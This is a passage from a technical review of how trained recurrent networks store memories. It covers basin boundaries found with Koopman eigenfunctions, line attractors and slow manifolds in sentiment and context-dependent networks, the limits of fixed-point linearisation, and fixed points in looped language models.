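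For a network of two or three units, we can find the boundaries by starting the network from a grid of states and colouring each state by the attractor it reaches. With ten values per unit, three units need 1,000 runs, but 64 units need 10⁶⁴. Ceni and colleagues avoided this problem in trained networks of 500 units by looking only where the inputs can push the state. They recorded how the state jumped at each pulse near an attractor, and found that three dimensions captured these jumps. A three-dimensional grid with 12 points along each side has only 1,728 points, but it doesn't show the effect of disturbances in the other 497 dimensions.

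Bisection is another method that needs little compute. It starts the network from the midpoint of a line between two attractors and checks which one the network reaches. It then repeats this on the half of the line whose ends lead to different attractors. Twenty repetitions locate a boundary crossing to within about a millionth of the original distance. But each line yields only one point on the boundary, and runs take longer the closer they start to it. If the saddle's repelling mode grows at a rate of 0.01 per unit of time, halving the distance to the boundary adds about 69 units of time to the run.

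Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, look for the whole boundary at once. They want a function ψ of the state that is zero on the separatrix and nonzero elsewhere, just as q is zero at fixed points. To get it, they require ψ to grow exponentially along every path that the network follows:

ψ(x(t)) = ψ(x(0))e^(λt), with λ > 0.

A function with this property is a Koopman eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ. A state on the separatrix that flows into a saddle stays in a bounded region and never reaches an attractor, so ψ can't grow forever along its path if ψ is finite and continuous there. ψ must therefore be zero on the separatrix, because any other starting value would keep growing. Inside a basin, ψ can grow without limit as the state approaches the attractor.

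Their one-dimensional example is dx/dt = x − x³, which has attractors at −1 and 1 and a separatrix at 0. For λ = 1, the function is

ψ(x) = x/√|1 − x²|.

At x = 0.1, ψ is about 0.1005. One unit of time later, the state has reached about 0.26 and ψ has grown by a factor of e, to about 0.273. The function is zero at x = 0 and infinite at the two attractors.

In larger systems, nobody can write down ψ, so Dabholkar and Barak train a second neural network to approximate it. Differentiating the growth rule gives ∇ψ·f = λψ, where f is the velocity, and training reduces the mismatch between the two sides at sampled states. This avoids simulating long runs near the boundary, but the equation also has unhelpful solutions, the simplest of which is ψ = 0 everywhere. Dabholkar and Barak discourage that solution by dividing the mismatch by the mismatch between sides taken from different, randomly paired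 states.

Another unhelpful solution is zero throughout one basin and correct in the other, so its zeros do not mark the boundary. An added penalty pushes the average of ψ towards zero, which favours functions that are positive in one basin and negative in the other. With more than two basins, a single function may find one boundary and ignore the rest. Dabholkar and Barak therefore train several functions, using samples from around boundary points already found by bisection. For a three-unit network trained on a two-bit flip-flop, two functions were enough, each capturing the boundary for one direction.

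They also tested a 64-unit network trained to remember one bit. A boundary in 64 dimensions can't be viewed directly, so they drew random curves between the two attractors and ran the network from 100 points on each curve to find where the curve crossed the boundary. The learned function ψ crossed zero in nearly the same places. This is good evidence that ψ locates the boundary in the region the curves cover, but the method doesn't guarantee that a small error in ψ means a small error in the boundary. It also requires knowing the network's velocity throughout the state space, which is easy for an artificial network but usually impossible for a brain.

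Their method can find boundaries that contain no fixed points. In one example, the state circles at a constant rate while its distance r from the centre follows dr/dt = (r − 2) − (r − 2)³. States settle on a circle of radius 1 or 3, and the boundary is an unstable cycle at r = 2, which minimising q does not reveal.

More recent work offers alternatives for particular situations. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025) presents an algorithm for networks made of linear pieces. It traces the edge of the basin by following the stable manifold outwards from a saddle or from an unstable cycle of several steps. Crabtree (2026), in *Generative Learning of Separatrices*, trains a classifier on sampled states labelled by the attractor they reach. The states with the least certain predictions give a first estimate of the boundary, and a generative model then produces more states like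 them. This method does not need the system's equations, but it needs enough labelled samples near the boundary.

### How hard is it to flip a memory?

With a basin map, we can calculate the size of the smallest disturbance that makes a network lose a memory, which is the distance from the attractor to the nearest state outside its basin. *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (2015) calls this distance the stability threshold. After any smaller disturbance, the network returns to the attractor. In the cube, it takes a push of 1.915 to flip one bit, about 2.71 to flip two at once and about 3.32 to flip all three.

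The eigenvalues at an attractor describe only small displacements, so they don't show how far away the boundary is. That distance also depends on the direction of the push. In their 64-unit network, Dabholkar and Barak searched for the closest state at which ψ is zero. It was closer than the crossings on the random curves and on the straight line to the other attractor, so the smallest push to the boundary did not point directly at the other memory.

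Some disturbances never occur in practice. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (2025) counts only states that a disturbance has some probability of producing, and sets the threshold to infinity if none of them lies outside the basin. Ceni and colleagues similarly calculate two thresholds for networks, one for pushes in any direction and one for pushes that the task's inputs can cause. The second is never smaller than the first, and if it is much larger, the network could be reliable on its task but still sensitive to noise.

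One hand-built network performs the two-bit task without errors but loses some memories more easily than others. It has two units, one per bit, with a positive connection between them that favours equal bits. A push of 0.49 is enough to knock it out of (1, −1) or (−1, 1), while leaving (1, 1) or (−1, −1) takes at least 1.39. This almost threefold difference doesn't show in the network's answers on the task.

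Basin maps can also explain mistakes. Ceni and colleagues trained 500-unit networks on the two-bit task by fitting only the output weights, with the outputs fed back into the network as in the 2013 study. One network had a mean squared error of about 10⁻³ and made a visible error around step 13,200. Its map showed six attractors, two more than the task needs. The network had moved from the correct attractor for (−1, −1) to an extra one, whose output was (−0.84, −0.40). The error did not last because the extra attractors partly served as substitutes for the correct ones, and the network could easily move from them to a correct attractor.

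They then compared two trained networks that had almost the same error, about 10⁻⁴, and added increasing amounts of noise to both. Performance broke down at a noise standard deviation of 0.08 in one network and 0.14 in the other. In the less robust network, the inputs could push the state into the basins of the wrong memories, and the basins of the right ones were uneven in size. Two networks are too few to establish a general rule, but the training error could not be used to predict which of these two would fail first.

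## How do trained networks store and add up graded quantities?

The flip-flop networks store their bits in separate attractors, so the state returns to the nearest attractor after a small disturbance. The same method would round a graded quantity, such as eye position or a running total, to the nearest attractor. A line attractor avoids this rounding, and the linear unit from the first section has one if its feedback weight w is exactly 1.

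### How exact does the weight have to be?

Without feedback, the unit's activity would decay with time constant τ. Feedback with weight w cancels a fraction w of the leak, which lengthens the time constant to τ/(1 − w). If τ is 100 milliseconds, a weight of 0.9 gives a time constant of one second, and a weight of 0.99 gives 10 seconds. At w = 0.98 the time constant is only 5 seconds, and at w = 1.01 the stored value grows by a factor of e every 10 seconds. To keep the time constant within 10% of 10 seconds, w has to stay between about 0.989 and 0.991.

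Neuroscientists call this the fine-tuning problem, and it applies to the eye-position circuit that Seung described in 1996. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to the Continuous Attractor* that a brain could not hold its weights at such exact values because learning keeps changing them and they also fluctuate on their own. Gradient training adjusts the weights in noisy steps of finite size, so we shouldn't expect it to land on the exact values either.

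### What survives when the weights are slightly wrong?

A network with two units shows what happens to a line attractor when its weights are a little off. Each unit inhibits the other with strength c:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − cx₂), dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − cx₁).

Ságodi and colleagues use c = 1, which makes every state on the straight line between (1, 0) and (0, 1) a fixed point. The Jacobian has eigenvalue 0 along the line and −2 across it, so a state pushed off the line quickly returns to it but doesn't drift along it. The network can store any number between −1 and 1 as the difference m = x₁ − x₂.

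If c is not exactly 1, subtracting one equation from the other gives dm/dt = (c − 1)m while both units are active. At c = 0.99, the only remaining fixed point is in the middle of the line, and every stored number decays towards zero with a time constant of 100. At c = 1.01, the middle becomes a saddle and the two ends become attractors, so a stored value of 0.5 grows until it reaches the end of the line after about 70 units of time. A 1% change in the weights therefore leaves the network with either no lasting memory or a one-bit memory instead of a graded one.

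After 10 units of time, though, the value has moved only from 0.5 to 0.45 in one network and to 0.55 in the other. In both networks, the state still returns to the line about 200 times faster than it moves along it.

Ságodi and colleagues use a theorem by Fenichel to show that this happens in general. The theorem covers smooth systems with a line, ring or surface of fixed points that is finite in extent and attracts nearby states from all sides at a rate clearly above zero. After any small enough change to the equations, a line, ring or surface of the same shape remains close to the original. It still attracts nearby states, and states on it stay on it, except possibly at its edges. The fixed points may disappear, but states on it then move only slowly. Ságodi and colleagues call what remains a slow manifold.

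They also show that the resulting memory error, averaged over all stored values, is at most the elapsed time multiplied by the highest speed on the manifold. In the two-unit network, m changes by at most 0.01 per unit of time, so the error after 10 units cannot exceed 0.1. For the stored value of 0.5, the error is about 0.05.

Conversely, if the drift on a slow manifold never exceeds some speed η, then changing the network's velocities by at most η is enough to turn the manifold into an exact continuous attractor. The maximum drift speed can therefore be used to measure how far a trained network is from an exact attractor. However, the change applies to the velocity at each state and not to the weights, so there may be no set of weights that produces the exact attractor.

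### Averaging the last two pulses

In 2013, Sussillo and Barak had already found a slow manifold in a network they trained to average the last two input pulses, which came 5 to 30 seconds apart.

A network that outputs the average of the last two pulses has to store two numbers, because the current average doesn't determine the next one. Pulses of 0.8 and then 0.2 average 0.5, as do two pulses of 0.5, but if the next pulse is 0, the correct output is 0.1 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. Sussillo and Barak note that a designer might therefore give the network a plane attractor, with one direction for each number.

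Training produced something close to that. The slow points formed a two-dimensional surface, and at each point two modes had eigenvalues near zero while the other 98 decayed quickly. The surface also contained two apparent fixed points. One attracted nearby states along both directions of the surface, while the second attracted them along one direction and repelled them along the other. Sussillo and Barak ran the network for 1,000 seconds from many of the slow points and saw that these two points organised the drift. A normal trial lasted about 30 seconds, too short for the drift to matter.

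The surface looks more complete than it is, because the cutoff admitted points with q as large as 10⁻⁴. At such points the state can move at 0.014 per second, which adds up to 0.42 over a 30-second gap. The network's typical output error was only about 0.0003, so either it stored its memories on much slower parts of the surface or the drift hardly affected the output. Sussillo and Barak also replaced the network with local linear systems, which were least accurate for the value it had to shift into the second slot. The linear description therefore explains how the network holds values better than how it moves them.

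Sussillo and Barak also tested how much the memory depended on exact weights. They added random noise to the weights between units in 50 copies of the network at each noise level. With a standard deviation of 0.006, the output drifted visibly and every slow point became faster, but the surface stayed in about the same place. The mean squared error remained below 0.01 on average.

A rough calculation suggests that this is about as robust as the hand-built unit. If the left and right eigenvectors of a slow mode point the same way, noise of this size shifts its eigenvalue by roughly 0.006. The time constant is then around 170 seconds, so a stored value changes by a little under a fifth over 30 seconds.

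### Counting positive and negative words

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues examined whether training also produces a line attractor on a task with real data, where nobody had designed the inputs to be simple. They trained networks to classify reviews as positive or negative, using Yelp reviews, IMDB film reviews, and sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They compared a simple ("vanilla") recurrent network with three gated architectures, the LSTM, the GRU and the UGRNN, in which learned multipliers control how much of the old state each unit keeps.

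Positive words moved the state one way and negative words the other, while neutral words had little effect. This suggested that the networks were adding up evidence along a line. The researchers derived four predictions from this idea and tested them in detail on an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews.

1. The fixed points should form a line that points in the same direction as the output weights. With the input set to zero, the search found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a curve in roughly that direction.
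2. Without input, the state should quickly reach the nearest fixed point and then stay there. Starting from random states that the network had visited, the motion almost stopped within a few steps. The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens (a token is roughly a word).
3. Near each fixed point, positive and negative words should push the state in opposite directions. They did, and neutral words pushed it much less.
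4. The network should carry these pushes along the line. The right eigenvector of the slowest mode did point along the line at the fixed points.

Together these results show that each word affects the final answer through a score that the network adds to the scores of the other words. The word immediately pushes the state by J_inp x, where x is the word's input vector and J_inp is the matrix of derivatives of the update with respect to the input. The left eigenvector ℓ of the slowest mode determines how much of the push lasts, so the state moves along the line by ℓ·(J_inp x), which works as the word's score.

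The average Yelp review has about 175 words. Over that length, the slowest mode, with a time constant of 1,000 tokens, keeps 84% of an early word's contribution. The next two modes, with time constants of about 100 tokens, keep only 17%, so only the slowest mode can weight words nearly equally across a whole review.

If the networks mostly add up word scores, they should not do much better than a model that does nothing else. The researchers compared them with a bag-of-words model, which gives each word a fixed score and ignores word order. These are the accuracies on test reviews:

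| Model | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% |
| Vanilla | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% |
| UGRNN | 95.67% | 87.96% | 77.74% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% |

On the IMDB reviews, the bag-of-words model beat all four networks. A simple sum therefore solves most of the task, which makes it less surprising that such different architectures learned the same mechanism. The agreement wasn't complete, because the vanilla network trained on Yelp reviews had an unstable oscillation.

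The line attractor also can't replace the LSTM. Predicting a single step from the linear approximation around the nearest fixed point gave an error of about 10% of the state's length, and one word may change the state by only slightly more than that. The errors accumulated over many steps, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the poor performance came from the approximation rather than from a limit of linear models.

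### How "not" changes the next word

Adding up word scores can't explain how a gated network processes "not bad" correctly. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), Maheswaranathan and Sussillo showed that their GRU used word order, since shuffling the words of the Yelp reviews reduced its accuracy by about four percentage points, to nearly that of a bag-of-words model.

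They first trained networks on an invented language in which one word doubled the value of the next word and another reversed the sign of the next four. These modifier words pushed the state off the line attractor instead of along it. J_inp was different there, so the same word moved the state differently. The modifier's effect ended when the state returned to the line.

The GRU trained on real reviews did the same. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo identified its modifiers by measuring how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed J_inp. The words with large effects included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely". A plane accounted for 96% of the variation in their pushes, with negating words on one side and intensifying words on the other. The pushes decayed along the plane's two directions with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens.

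To test whether the GRU needed this plane, they removed the state's component in the plane at every step. The network then stopped responding properly to modifiers but still added up the scores of individual words. This is stronger evidence than the alignment of eigenvectors, because it shows what happens when the proposed mechanism is missing.

They also built the mechanism into a bag-of-words model. They gave each word extra scores that applied after a modifier and faded over the following words, and they treated the beginning and end of a review as modifiers too. Accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, about 90% of the way to the GRU's 95.84%.

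As in the flip-flop network, a plot of the leading principal components shows only part of the mechanism. The first two components show the line attractor clearly but not the modifier plane.

### Choosing which input to add up

A network may also have to add up one input while ignoring another, and switch between them when the context changes. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, studied this problem in two monkeys and a trained network. The monkeys watched a cloud of moving, coloured dots. Depending on a cue, they had to look at one of two targets to report either the main direction of motion or the main colour.

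Mante and colleagues recorded from the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in such decisions, and found evidence against the obvious explanation that the brain filters out the irrelevant input before it reaches the neurons that add up the evidence. In one monkey, strong, irrelevant motion affected the motion signal more than moderate, relevant motion did, but it hardly affected the monkey's choice. They also found little evidence that context changes the direction in which the input or the choice appears in state space. The second monkey's motion signals led to the same conclusions, but its colour signals were ambiguous.

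Mante and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on a similar task. It received noisy motion and colour signals, whose strength did not depend on the context, and an input indicating which signal to use. Its output was essentially the sum of the relevant signal over time, up to a limit, and the irrelevant signal had no effect on it. The researchers explained this with an approximate line attractor and what they called a selection vector.

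The selection vector s is the left eigenvector of the slow mode, scaled as in the earlier examples. If an input pushes the state by i, the state eventually moves along the line by s·i, as *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (2024) also explains. An input at right angles to the selection vector therefore has no lasting effect on the state's position along the line, even if the network receives that input at full strength.

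Two variables are enough to show how this works:

dx₁/dt = kx₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂.

Every state with x₂ = 0 is a fixed point, so x₁ can store the evidence. Let a motion pulse push the state by (1, 1) and a colour pulse push it by (1, −1) in both contexts. The context sets only k, which is 1 when motion is relevant and −1 when colour is relevant. The selection vector is (1, k).

| Context | Selection vector | State after a motion pulse | State after a colour pulse |
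|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Colour | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |

A motion pulse that arrives when the state is at (0, 0) moves it to (1, 1) in both contexts. In the motion context, x₂ then decays from 1 to 0 and adds 1 to x₁ on the way, so the state ends at (2, 0). In the colour context, the same decay subtracts 1 from x₁, so the state returns to (0, 0). The difference appears only as the state relaxes back to the line, so the initial effect does not show whether the network will use the pulse.

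With a third variable, neither input needs to push the state along the line, which is closer to what the recordings showed. If motion pushes by (0, 1, 0) and colour by (0, 0, 1), then the selection vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) pick out motion and colour respectively. The state arcs away from the line and returns to it further along, much as the recorded activity did.

In this example k changes with the context, but a trained network has fixed weights. Its Jacobian can still change, because each entry depends on a weight multiplied by the slope of a unit's nonlinear function. A constant context input can push some units onto the flat part of the function, where they barely respond to further input. This weakens their influence on the other units.

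The trained network shows that this mechanism works, but not that monkeys use it. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (2024), Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani fitted the recordings equally well with a model in which context slightly changes the inputs. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* (2025) argues that the usual analysis of neural dynamics can't distinguish the main candidate mechanisms.

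### Is "approximate line attractor" a fair name?

None of these studies found an exact line or plane of fixed points in a trained network. One could object that a few attractors with slow motion between them are a different kind of system, and that calling that a line attractor describes what the researchers expected to find rather than what they found.

But many hand-built models also lack an exact continuous attractor. Ságodi and colleagues examined several designs for a ring attractor, which is a line attractor closed into a loop so that it can store a direction. One common design has a continuous ring only with infinitely many units. With N units, it has N separate stable points. A six-neuron model of the fruit fly's sense of direction has an exact ring, but random changes to its weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 left between 2 and 12 isolated fixed points. In all the designs,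 a ring-shaped slow manifold remained.

The same researchers then trained networks to remember a direction or to track one by adding up turning speeds. They trained ten networks of each of five types at each of three sizes (64, 128 and 256 units). The networks they examined had rings of states along which the network's state moved slowly, usually with stable points and saddles alternating around the ring. Less often, the state kept circling slowly. The number of fixed points varied a lot between networks, but the overall shape did not.

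This agreement results partly from the setup. Ságodi and colleagues added noise to the state during training, which favours networks that return to a manifold after a disturbance. They also required a linear output, which makes it hard to store a direction in, for example, the timing of an oscillation. They acknowledge that their theory does not rule out good solutions far from any continuous attractor.

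The number of fixed points matters if the network has to remember for longer than it did in training. Eight evenly spaced stable points on a ring are 45 degrees apart, so a stored direction can eventually drift by up to 22.5 degrees. If the state keeps circling, the error can reach 180 degrees. The networks were trained on sequences of 256 steps, and some that were equally accurate over those steps differed greatly in accuracy afterward.

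The name "line attractor" is therefore fair if it is given with a duration and how much faster the state returns to the line than it moves along it. Over 30 seconds, the moving-average network meets this standard well, with two slow modes and 98 fast ones. The sentiment LSTM is a less clear case. Its slowest mode lasts about ten times as long as the next two, but those two still last for more than half of an average review, so the state can drift some way off the line.

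The term doesn't fit every network that classifies text. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) examined networks that sort requests to a voice assistant into seven types, such as asking for the weather or playing music. Earlier work on text classification suggested that a network with seven classes should store evidence on a six-dimensional attractor, because only the differences between the seven scores matter. Instead, the paper found separate stable points and saddles, and the states usually occupied fewer than six dimensions.

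Each network that the paper lists had only three to five stable points, so unless the search missed some, the seven types cannot each have their own attractor. Yet the states at the ends of sentences formed seven distinct clusters. The network answers as soon as the sentence ends, so these clusters need not be stable.

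## Where does the fixed-point description break down?

A fixed point and its eigenvalues describe how a network's state moves near that point while the input stays constant. But a network may operate far from any fixed point or receive a new input at every step. It may also stop before it settles, which can easily happen on short sequences like the intent classifiers' requests.

### Activity far from any fixed point

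Linearisation worked even away from the fixed points in the 2013 frequency network, with the linear term staying at least twice as large as the quadratic one. But at the four slowest of the 51 frequencies, the search found two fixed points, one inside the loop and one outside it. Sussillo and Barak used the inner one because it matched the other 47 cases. They would have had less reason to prefer it if they had studied only one frequency.

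We can't assume that another network will be as cooperative. Suppose a state circles the origin at distance r and angle θ, with

dr/dt = r − r³, dθ/dt = 1 + cr².

Every state except the origin ends up on the circle of radius 1, where it rotates at a rate of 1 + c. The eigenvalues at the origin are 1 ± i for every c, so the predicted rate is always 1. This is exact for c = 0, but for c = 1 the state rotates twice as fast as predicted. Comparing the linear and quadratic terms doesn't reveal the error, because the quadratic term at the origin is zero in both cases and the error comes from cubic terms. The error can be detected by comparing the predicted frequency with the measured one, as Sussillo and Barak also did.

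Linearisation can be uninformative even next to a fixed point. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, justify the method by citing a theorem that a system behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation near a fixed point. The theorem requires that no mode is exactly balanced between growth and decay. For example, dx/dt = −x³ and dx/dt = x³ have the same linear approximation at x = 0, dx/dt = 0, but −x³ pulls states back to 0 and x³ drives them away. Networks that store graded quantities have modes close to this balance, so the theorem helps least with the modes that hold the memory. Smith and colleagues say this has not caused major problems in practice.

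### Which fixed point, and for how many steps?

If a network has several fixed points, we have to decide which one to linearise around at each moment. We usually choose the nearest, but it may not be a good choice. In the one-bit memory from the first section, the true speed halfway between the fixed points at 0 and 1.915 is 0.53. Linearising around 0 predicts a speed of 0.96, and linearising around 1.915 predicts 0.80.

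Errors like this also accumulate, as they did in the linearised sentiment LSTM, so earlier studies often predicted only one step ahead and restarted each prediction from the network's true state. This method tests whether the linear pieces describe single steps, but not whether they can carry out the whole computation.

Smith and colleagues tackled both problems by training a linear approximation together with the network. Their system has three parts: the recurrent network itself, a second state a(t) that follows linear dynamics, and a small "expansion network" that looks at a(t−1) and chooses the point e(t) to linearise around. The linear state then follows

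a(t) = e(t) + M(a(t−1) − e(t)) + J_inp(u(t) − u*).

M and J_inp are the same state and input derivatives as before, now evaluated at e(t), and u* is a reference input, usually zero. The linear system takes these matrices from the recurrent network, so its dynamics don't have to be learned separately.

Training minimises a weighted sum of four quantities:

- the recurrent network's error on the task;
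- the linear system's error on the task;
- the squared distance that the recurrent network would move e(t) in one step, which is zero if e(t) is a fixed point;
- the squared distance between the linear state and the recurrent network's state.

In the experiments, the fixed-point term had the largest weight, 100, compared with 1 to 3 for the task errors. This matters because the equation for a(t) treats e(t) as an exact fixed point and ignores any remaining motion at that point.

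Smith and colleagues first tried the method on the three-bit flip-flop, using networks of 100 gated units and trials of 25 steps. They trained ten networks with the linear system and ten without it. For the networks trained without it, they searched for fixed points after training and used them to predict one step at a time. The jointly trained linear system had a much smaller error, even though it ran through whole trials without being reset to the true state.

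However, the two methods approximated different networks. The ordinary networks had the familiar stable points at the corners of a cube, with saddles between them. Joint training produced eight points that were only marginally stable, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. Activity along such a mode takes at least 39 steps to shrink or grow by a factor of e, so the network does not need true attractors for a 25-step trial. When Smith and colleagues started joint training from the weights of an ordinary trained network, the saddles disappeared and the network reached the same marginally stable solution. Part of the improvement therefore came from making the network easier to approximate.

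The new solution is easy to interpret. At each of the eight points, the left eigenvectors of the slow modes respond only to pulses that should flip a bit. In the state (−1, 1, −1), for example, they respond to +1 on the first input, −1 on the second and +1 on the third, but not to the three pulses that would repeat a stored value. But this explains only the jointly trained network, and understanding the original one would still require analysing its saddles.

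Joint training doesn't always change the mechanism. On a task like the motion-and-colour task, Smith and colleagues found a line attractor and a selection vector in each context, whether or not they used joint training. They also fitted the system to recordings of 202 neurons from a monkey making reaching movements. The expansion points varied a little, but the linear dynamics around them were the same at every moment of every trial, so a single linear system was enough to generate the fitted activity. However, a model fitted to some of a brain's neurons may differ from the circuit itself.

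Smith and colleagues suggest using their method to find the limits of fixed-point analysis, since the method should fail on a network that linear pieces can't describe. Such a failure would be informative, but a success is harder to interpret, because training may have changed the network's mechanism into one that linear pieces can describe.

### When the input never stays still

When the input changes at every step, so do the fixed points. For example, a single unit with the update x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) has a fixed point at 2 when the input is 1 and at −2 when the input is −1. If the input alternates between these values, the state ends up alternating between ⅔ and −⅔, far from both fixed points. If each input lasts ten steps instead, the state gets to within about 0.004 of the current fixed point before the input changes.

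Whether the fixed-point description holds depends on how fast the network settles compared with how fast its input changes. In 2013, Sussillo and Barak left analyzing networks while their input changes as a possible extension of their method. Researchers can freeze the input at any step and find the fixed points for that step, but they must also show how closely the network's state follows those points.

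### Growth before decay

In the two-variable system, a disturbance at a stable point briefly spread to the second variable while shrinking overall. In other networks, the whole disturbance can grow before it shrinks, even if every mode decays. For example, a two-unit network whose update matrix has rows (0.6, 4) and (0, 0.4) has eigenvalues 0.6 and 0.4, so both modes shrink at every step. If the network starts at (0, 1), its state develops as follows.

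| Step | First unit | Second unit | Distance from the fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 4.02 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.16 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 0.064 | 3.04 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 0.026 | 2.08 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.004 | 0.85 |

The disturbance quadruples before it shrinks, and it takes six steps to become smaller than it was at the start. It grows because the eigenvectors, (1, 0) and (1, −0.05), point in almost the same direction. The disturbance (0, 1) equals 20 times the first minus 20 times the second, so it starts as two large contributions that nearly cancel. These decay at different rates, so they stop cancelling, and after t steps the first unit has the value 20(0.6ᵗ − 0.4ᵗ).

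A matrix is called normal if its eigenvectors are at right angles, and under a normal matrix with these eigenvalues no disturbance would grow. In a non-normal network, a small push can grow enough to move the state out of the region where the linear approximation holds, or into another basin. In this example, a push of size 1 could carry the state across a basin boundary three units away, even though both eigenvalues indicate a stable point.

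Reporting the largest singular value of the Jacobian as well would remedy this. That value, about 4.06 here, is the largest factor by which one step can stretch a small displacement. Testing a few random directions is a poor substitute in a large network, because displacements may grow in only a few directions.

### A fixed point that keeps moving

The Continuous Thought Machine, the image classifier from the first section, has both a changing update and non-normal growth. It has 4,096 units and runs for 50 internal steps, or ticks, on each image. At every tick it selects which parts of the image to attend to, updates its state, and adds to a memory of which units have been active together. It computes its answer from this memory.

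*Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, the October 2026 study of this network, froze the memory, the image features and the recent history at a given tick, which turns the update into an ordinary map from one state to the next. Repeating the frozen map led to a fixed point in 3,055 of 3,072 combinations of image and tick. The largest eigenvalue at these fixed points had a median magnitude of 0.15, so the attraction is strong. In a further 3,456 runs from random states or from the states of other images, the network always reached the same fixed point, so there was no sign of a second basin.

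In normal operation the fixed point moves at every tick, and the state lags one tick behind it. On average, the state was 41.4 units from the current fixed point, 5.9 from the previous one, and 40.7 from the one before that.

Much of this lag follows from the strong attraction. One update reduces the state's distance to the fixed point to about 11% of what it was, but the fixed point then moves by about 37 units, and the state is far away again. Any network that settles this fast while its fixed point jumps this far would show the same lag. The path of the fixed point is more informative, and 77% of its squared movement is the same for all images.

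To see what training adds, the study compared the trained network with one that had the same trained image features but random recurrent weights. The random network was also stable, with a median largest eigenvalue of 0.24, but the two differed in non-normality. One step could stretch some displacements in the trained network by a median factor of 3.2, and by 74 in the most extreme case, whereas no displacement in the random network could grow in one step. Two smaller versions of the trained network, trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, showed little or no such growth, so it is not necessary for every task with this design.

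Nobody knows what the growth is for. The study found evidence against the idea that it produces the waves of activity that travel across the network's units. If it did, units further along the chain of amplification should peak later, but the rank correlation between a unit's position in the chain and the time of its peak was only −0.08.

The fixed points also leave out an important part of how the classifier decides. Freezing the state after tick 4 while the memory continued to accumulate made the network more confident, but reduced its accuracy at the last tick from 73% to 28%. Freezing the state after tick 10 or 20 reduced accuracy to 2–3%. Feeding the memory all the usual states in random order barely changed the final accuracy. The answer therefore depends on the range of states the network visits, and describing any one state, including the fixed point it approaches, is not enough.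 These results come from a single trained ImageNet network, so we don't know how far they apply to the same design on other tasks.

### Language models that loop

A looped language model passes each token through the same block of layers several times before predicting the next token, whereas most language models pass it once through a stack of different layers. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) writes this as h(t+1) = Φ(h(t)), where t counts the loops, so the model is a recurrent network within each prediction. The text stays constant during the loops, which makes fixed points easier to define than in a network that reads a new word at every step.

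Researchers disagree about whether looped models should have fixed points. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) describes one group that does without them and uses a small, fixed number of loops, and another that trains models to settle into one and runs them for many more loops. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics* takes the second view and treats a fixed point as a sign that the model has finished reasoning.

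Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four existing models for 128 loops on school maths problems. Huginn, Parcae and a converted version of Llama settled quickly, while Ouro kept drifting. In the three that settled, each layer in the block had its own fixed point. From then on, the state after the third layer, for example, was the same in every loop but differed from the state after the fourth. The same behaviour therefore looks like a cycle if we record the state after every layer, and like a fixed point if we record it once per loop.

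Settling doesn't show that a model has finished reasoning, because untrained models can settle too. Blayney and colleagues tested 12-layer models with random weights. Most designs settled when they received the original input again in every loop, and none settled without it. A simplified update without the nonlinear part, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Be, partly explains why. Here x is the state and e is the input. Without the repeated input, A is the identity matrix, so the old state never fades. With the repeated input, the usual random starting weights give A eigenvalues below 1 in magnitude, at least in large models, so the old state fades.

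The same experiment shows how a measurement can falsely indicate a fixed point. In one design without the repeated input, the length of the state vector grew without limit, so each loop changed its direction less and less. A measure that compares only directions, such as cosine similarity, therefore made the model appear to be settling.

Settling does have practical benefits. Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae with at most 16 loops, varying how much of the old state they carried over. The version that carried over all of the old state became worse at predicting text when it ran for more loops than in training, while versions that let the old state fade stayed consistent. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* tested a shortcut that saves memory by sharing stored attention data between loops. The shortcut works only if later loops change little. In a model with 1.6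 billion weights, always trained with the same number of loops, it reduced accuracy on maths problems from 50.6% to 21.2%. Models trained to have suitable fixed points lost at most 0.4 points on average across a set of tasks.

Even in models that usually settle, some tokens' states do not. Earlier work on Huginn found tokens whose states circle in orbits or slide steadily in one direction. Blayney and colleagues classified all the tokens in the maths test set and found such behaviour in about 0.02% of them, or 0.14% when a long description of the assistant's character came before the question. With that description, 2.8% of the questions contained at least one such token. They chose the thresholds by eye, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the behaviour was rare under every setting they tried. These tokens may still be important, since Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes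 Earlier Than You Think*, note that previous studies saw orbits and drifts especially on tokens that need more computation.

### Settled at one input, circling at another

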